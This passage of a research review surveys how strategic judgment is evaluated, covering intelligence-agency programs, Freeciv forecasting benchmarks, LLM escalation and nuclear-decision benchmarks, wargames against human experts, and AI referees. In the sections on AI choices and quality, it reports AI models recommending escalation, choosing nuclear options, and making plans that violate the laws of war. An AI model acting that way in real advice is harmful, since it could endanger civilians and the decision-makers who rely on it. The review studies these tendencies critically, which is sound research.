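A companion study, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, partly addressed this problem by comparing raters' grades with those of experts who had helped develop the problems. Training could substantially improve agreement between the two sets of grades. The study did not settle whether better-reasoned reports also reach more accurate conclusions, which is what an agency most needs to know.

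Van Gelder's group was one of four teams in CREATE, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* describes the aim as improving analysts' reasoning by combining crowdsourcing with structured techniques. The teams built systems in which groups worked on a problem together and wrote a report. Grades for such reports can show that one system produces better-argued work than another, but not that a government would make better decisions using that system, since a well-argued report can be wrong.

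### Rerunning history in simulated worlds

Officials who review a failure usually conclude that a different action would have prevented it. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, which describes another IARPA program, calls such claims counterfactual forecasts and points out that official lessons often rest on them. Nobody can check these forecasts against real history, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, which researchers can rerun with one action changed.

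IARPA's public summary of the program gives no accuracy figures. A poster by Widmer (2021) reports a narrower result from a counterfactual forecasting competition that used simulated games. Small teams made the best forecasts when the organisers combined several judgments from each member, which worked better than giving more weight to members who had performed well.

In the Ground Truth program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, designers built simulated societies whose causes and effects they knew exactly (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022). Research teams then studied these societies from the outside and tried to explain them, predict their future and recommend actions. Recommending actions is the closest of these tasks to making a strategic decision, and the designers could check the recommendations.

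*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to AI using Freeciv, a computer game in which civilizations compete over hundreds of turns. A model reads a report on the world at turn 60 and forecasts its state at later turns, for instance whether one civilization will have more than 25 cities. For some questions, the researchers copied the saved game, switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the altered world run. They then scored forecasts about that world.

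The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead. At 150 turns the average was 0.287, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The results can't show whether AI or people forecast better in this world, because these are not the newest models and only ten people took part in a pilot, which used a different type of question. Lee and colleagues describe their altered worlds as demonstrations, too few for a full test.

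They suggest running the same world many times with different random events and comparing a forecast with how often the predicted outcome occurs. The same method could score decisions. Suppose a player attacks a neighbour and loses. If the player's civilization survives in 620 of 1,000 reruns with the attack and 550 of 1,000 without it, attacking was the better choice for survival, despite the defeat.

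Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules, whereas a real adversary may change its behaviour once it notices a pattern. A simulation's designers also decide how its world responds to each action, so a high score may reflect skill at guessing their assumptions.

### Matching a trusted decision-maker

DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment, a program on difficult decisions such as battlefield triage, and observed that two experienced leaders in the same situation may decide differently. The program therefore tested whether an algorithm could decide as a particular trusted person would, rather than whether it could find the right answer.

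In the design Turek (2024) describes, researchers identify attributes that shape a trusted person's decisions and build algorithms to match them. A numerical alignment score measures how close the match is. The program also measures trust, defined as a person's willingness to hand difficult decisions to the algorithm.

Kitware, one of the contractors, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its algorithms matched human decision-makers on several attributes and earned higher trust ratings than the baseline models. McVay also reports in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that alignment predicted trust. The program has since moved on to cybersecurity.

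These results support the idea that people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm that decides as they would. They don't show that using such an algorithm would save more patients. Suppose one medic gives the last unit of blood to the patient in most danger, and another gives it to the patient most likely to live. Each medic could have an algorithm that matches their decisions perfectly, even if one of the policies would lead to many more deaths. Someone with a harmful habit might also trust an algorithm more because it reproduces that habit.

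### What AI models tend to choose

Most AI tests in this field measure what a model usually recommends. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models questions built from 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others. All of them treated countries differently, often recommending less forceful action for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. The researchers state that the benchmark has no correct answers and measures preferences.

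A tendency is informative only if it is stable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models each question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

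Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily an error, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. A low rate of nuclear threats doesn't prove good judgment either, because a threat might start a war or deter one. The benchmark doesn't simulate what happens next and has no human answers for comparison.

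Models' tendencies also depend on how researchers set up the game. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), found that most models rarely de-escalated, even in neutral scenarios. It suggested that models had learned this from academic writing, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models.

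*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. In the first two set-ups, AI players representing two nuclear powers avoided war over a disputed border. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Each set-up was run only a few times, but the results tentatively suggest that some of the escalation in earlier studies came from the goals that researchers gave the models.

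### Comparisons with human players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams of national-security experts, 214 people in all, play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Language models simulated other teams in the same crisis. The researchers designed the game to have no best action.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 is the oldest and least capable of the three, which suggests that agreement with experts doesn't measure the quality of a model's strategy. It was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels. None of the models imitated differences between people well. Their choices hardly changed when the researchers described every player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath.

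Whether AI is more aggressive than people varies between studies. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than the experts. In *Artificial Instinct*, the National Security Institute's report on another Taiwan war game, the humans escalated while the AI played defensively.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with student teams in four simulated crises. In the first round, the two closest models made the same choice as the students slightly more than half the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choice would match the students 17–33% of the time. Either the models or the students may have reasoned badly in the second round. Only one student team played each role, so it isn't known how often a second team would have agreed with the first.

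Realism can even conflict with quality, because an AI that makes wiser decisions than the government it is playing would score lower for realism. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a war game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced an AI playing Russia. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia found much of its behaviour plausible, including its use of ambiguous pressure short of open conflict, but criticised it as too rational and predictable.

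### Attempts to measure quality

None of these studies shows that an AI has better strategic judgment than human experts, and few were designed to test this. Two other studies come closer to scoring the quality of decisions.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. AI judges scored the models' plans on choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of their own forces. The historical record can't confirm these scores because it shows only how the real commander's decision turned out. The benchmark also checks whether plans comply with the laws of war, using constraints identified by legal experts. Some small models' plans violated these laws in nearly 70% of cases. A legal check can identify unacceptable plans, but it doesn't show which lawful plans are wise.

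*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play one another in simulated nuclear crises, and every game had a winner. Claude Sonnet 4 won eight of its twelve games, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini 3 Flash won four. A player no better than its opponents would win at least eight of twelve about 19% of the time. Claude won every game it played without a deadline but only a third of those with one, so its overall record depends on the mix of scenarios. No people played, and winning under the simulation's rules may not be what a government should want in a nuclear crisis.

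In many war games, a referee decides whether each action succeeds, and the referee may now be an AI. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how consistent AI referees are, using 378 actions from an AI-refereed exercise. The referee set the number a die had to reach for an action to succeed, and Epstein kept the die rolls fixed. Repeating the process changed 14–16% of the outcomes when a model could set that number freely, and 3–6% when it could only adjust a number from the rulebook.

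Averages can hide such changes. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings. Epstein measured only how stable the rulings were, not whether they were right.

League and Dawson suggest that future research examine whether people or AI make better strategic decisions. They also suggest comparing AI players with mathematically optimal play, which researchers can calculate for some simple games. In a richer simulation, researchers could give experts and models the same saved positions and rerun the simulation hundreds of times after each choice. If the models' choices led to better results on goals fixed in advance, the models would have shown better judgment in that simulation. It would be much harder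 to show that the advantage carries over to a nuclear crisis. As League and Dawson note, nobody has fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of decisions at that level to check the simulation against.
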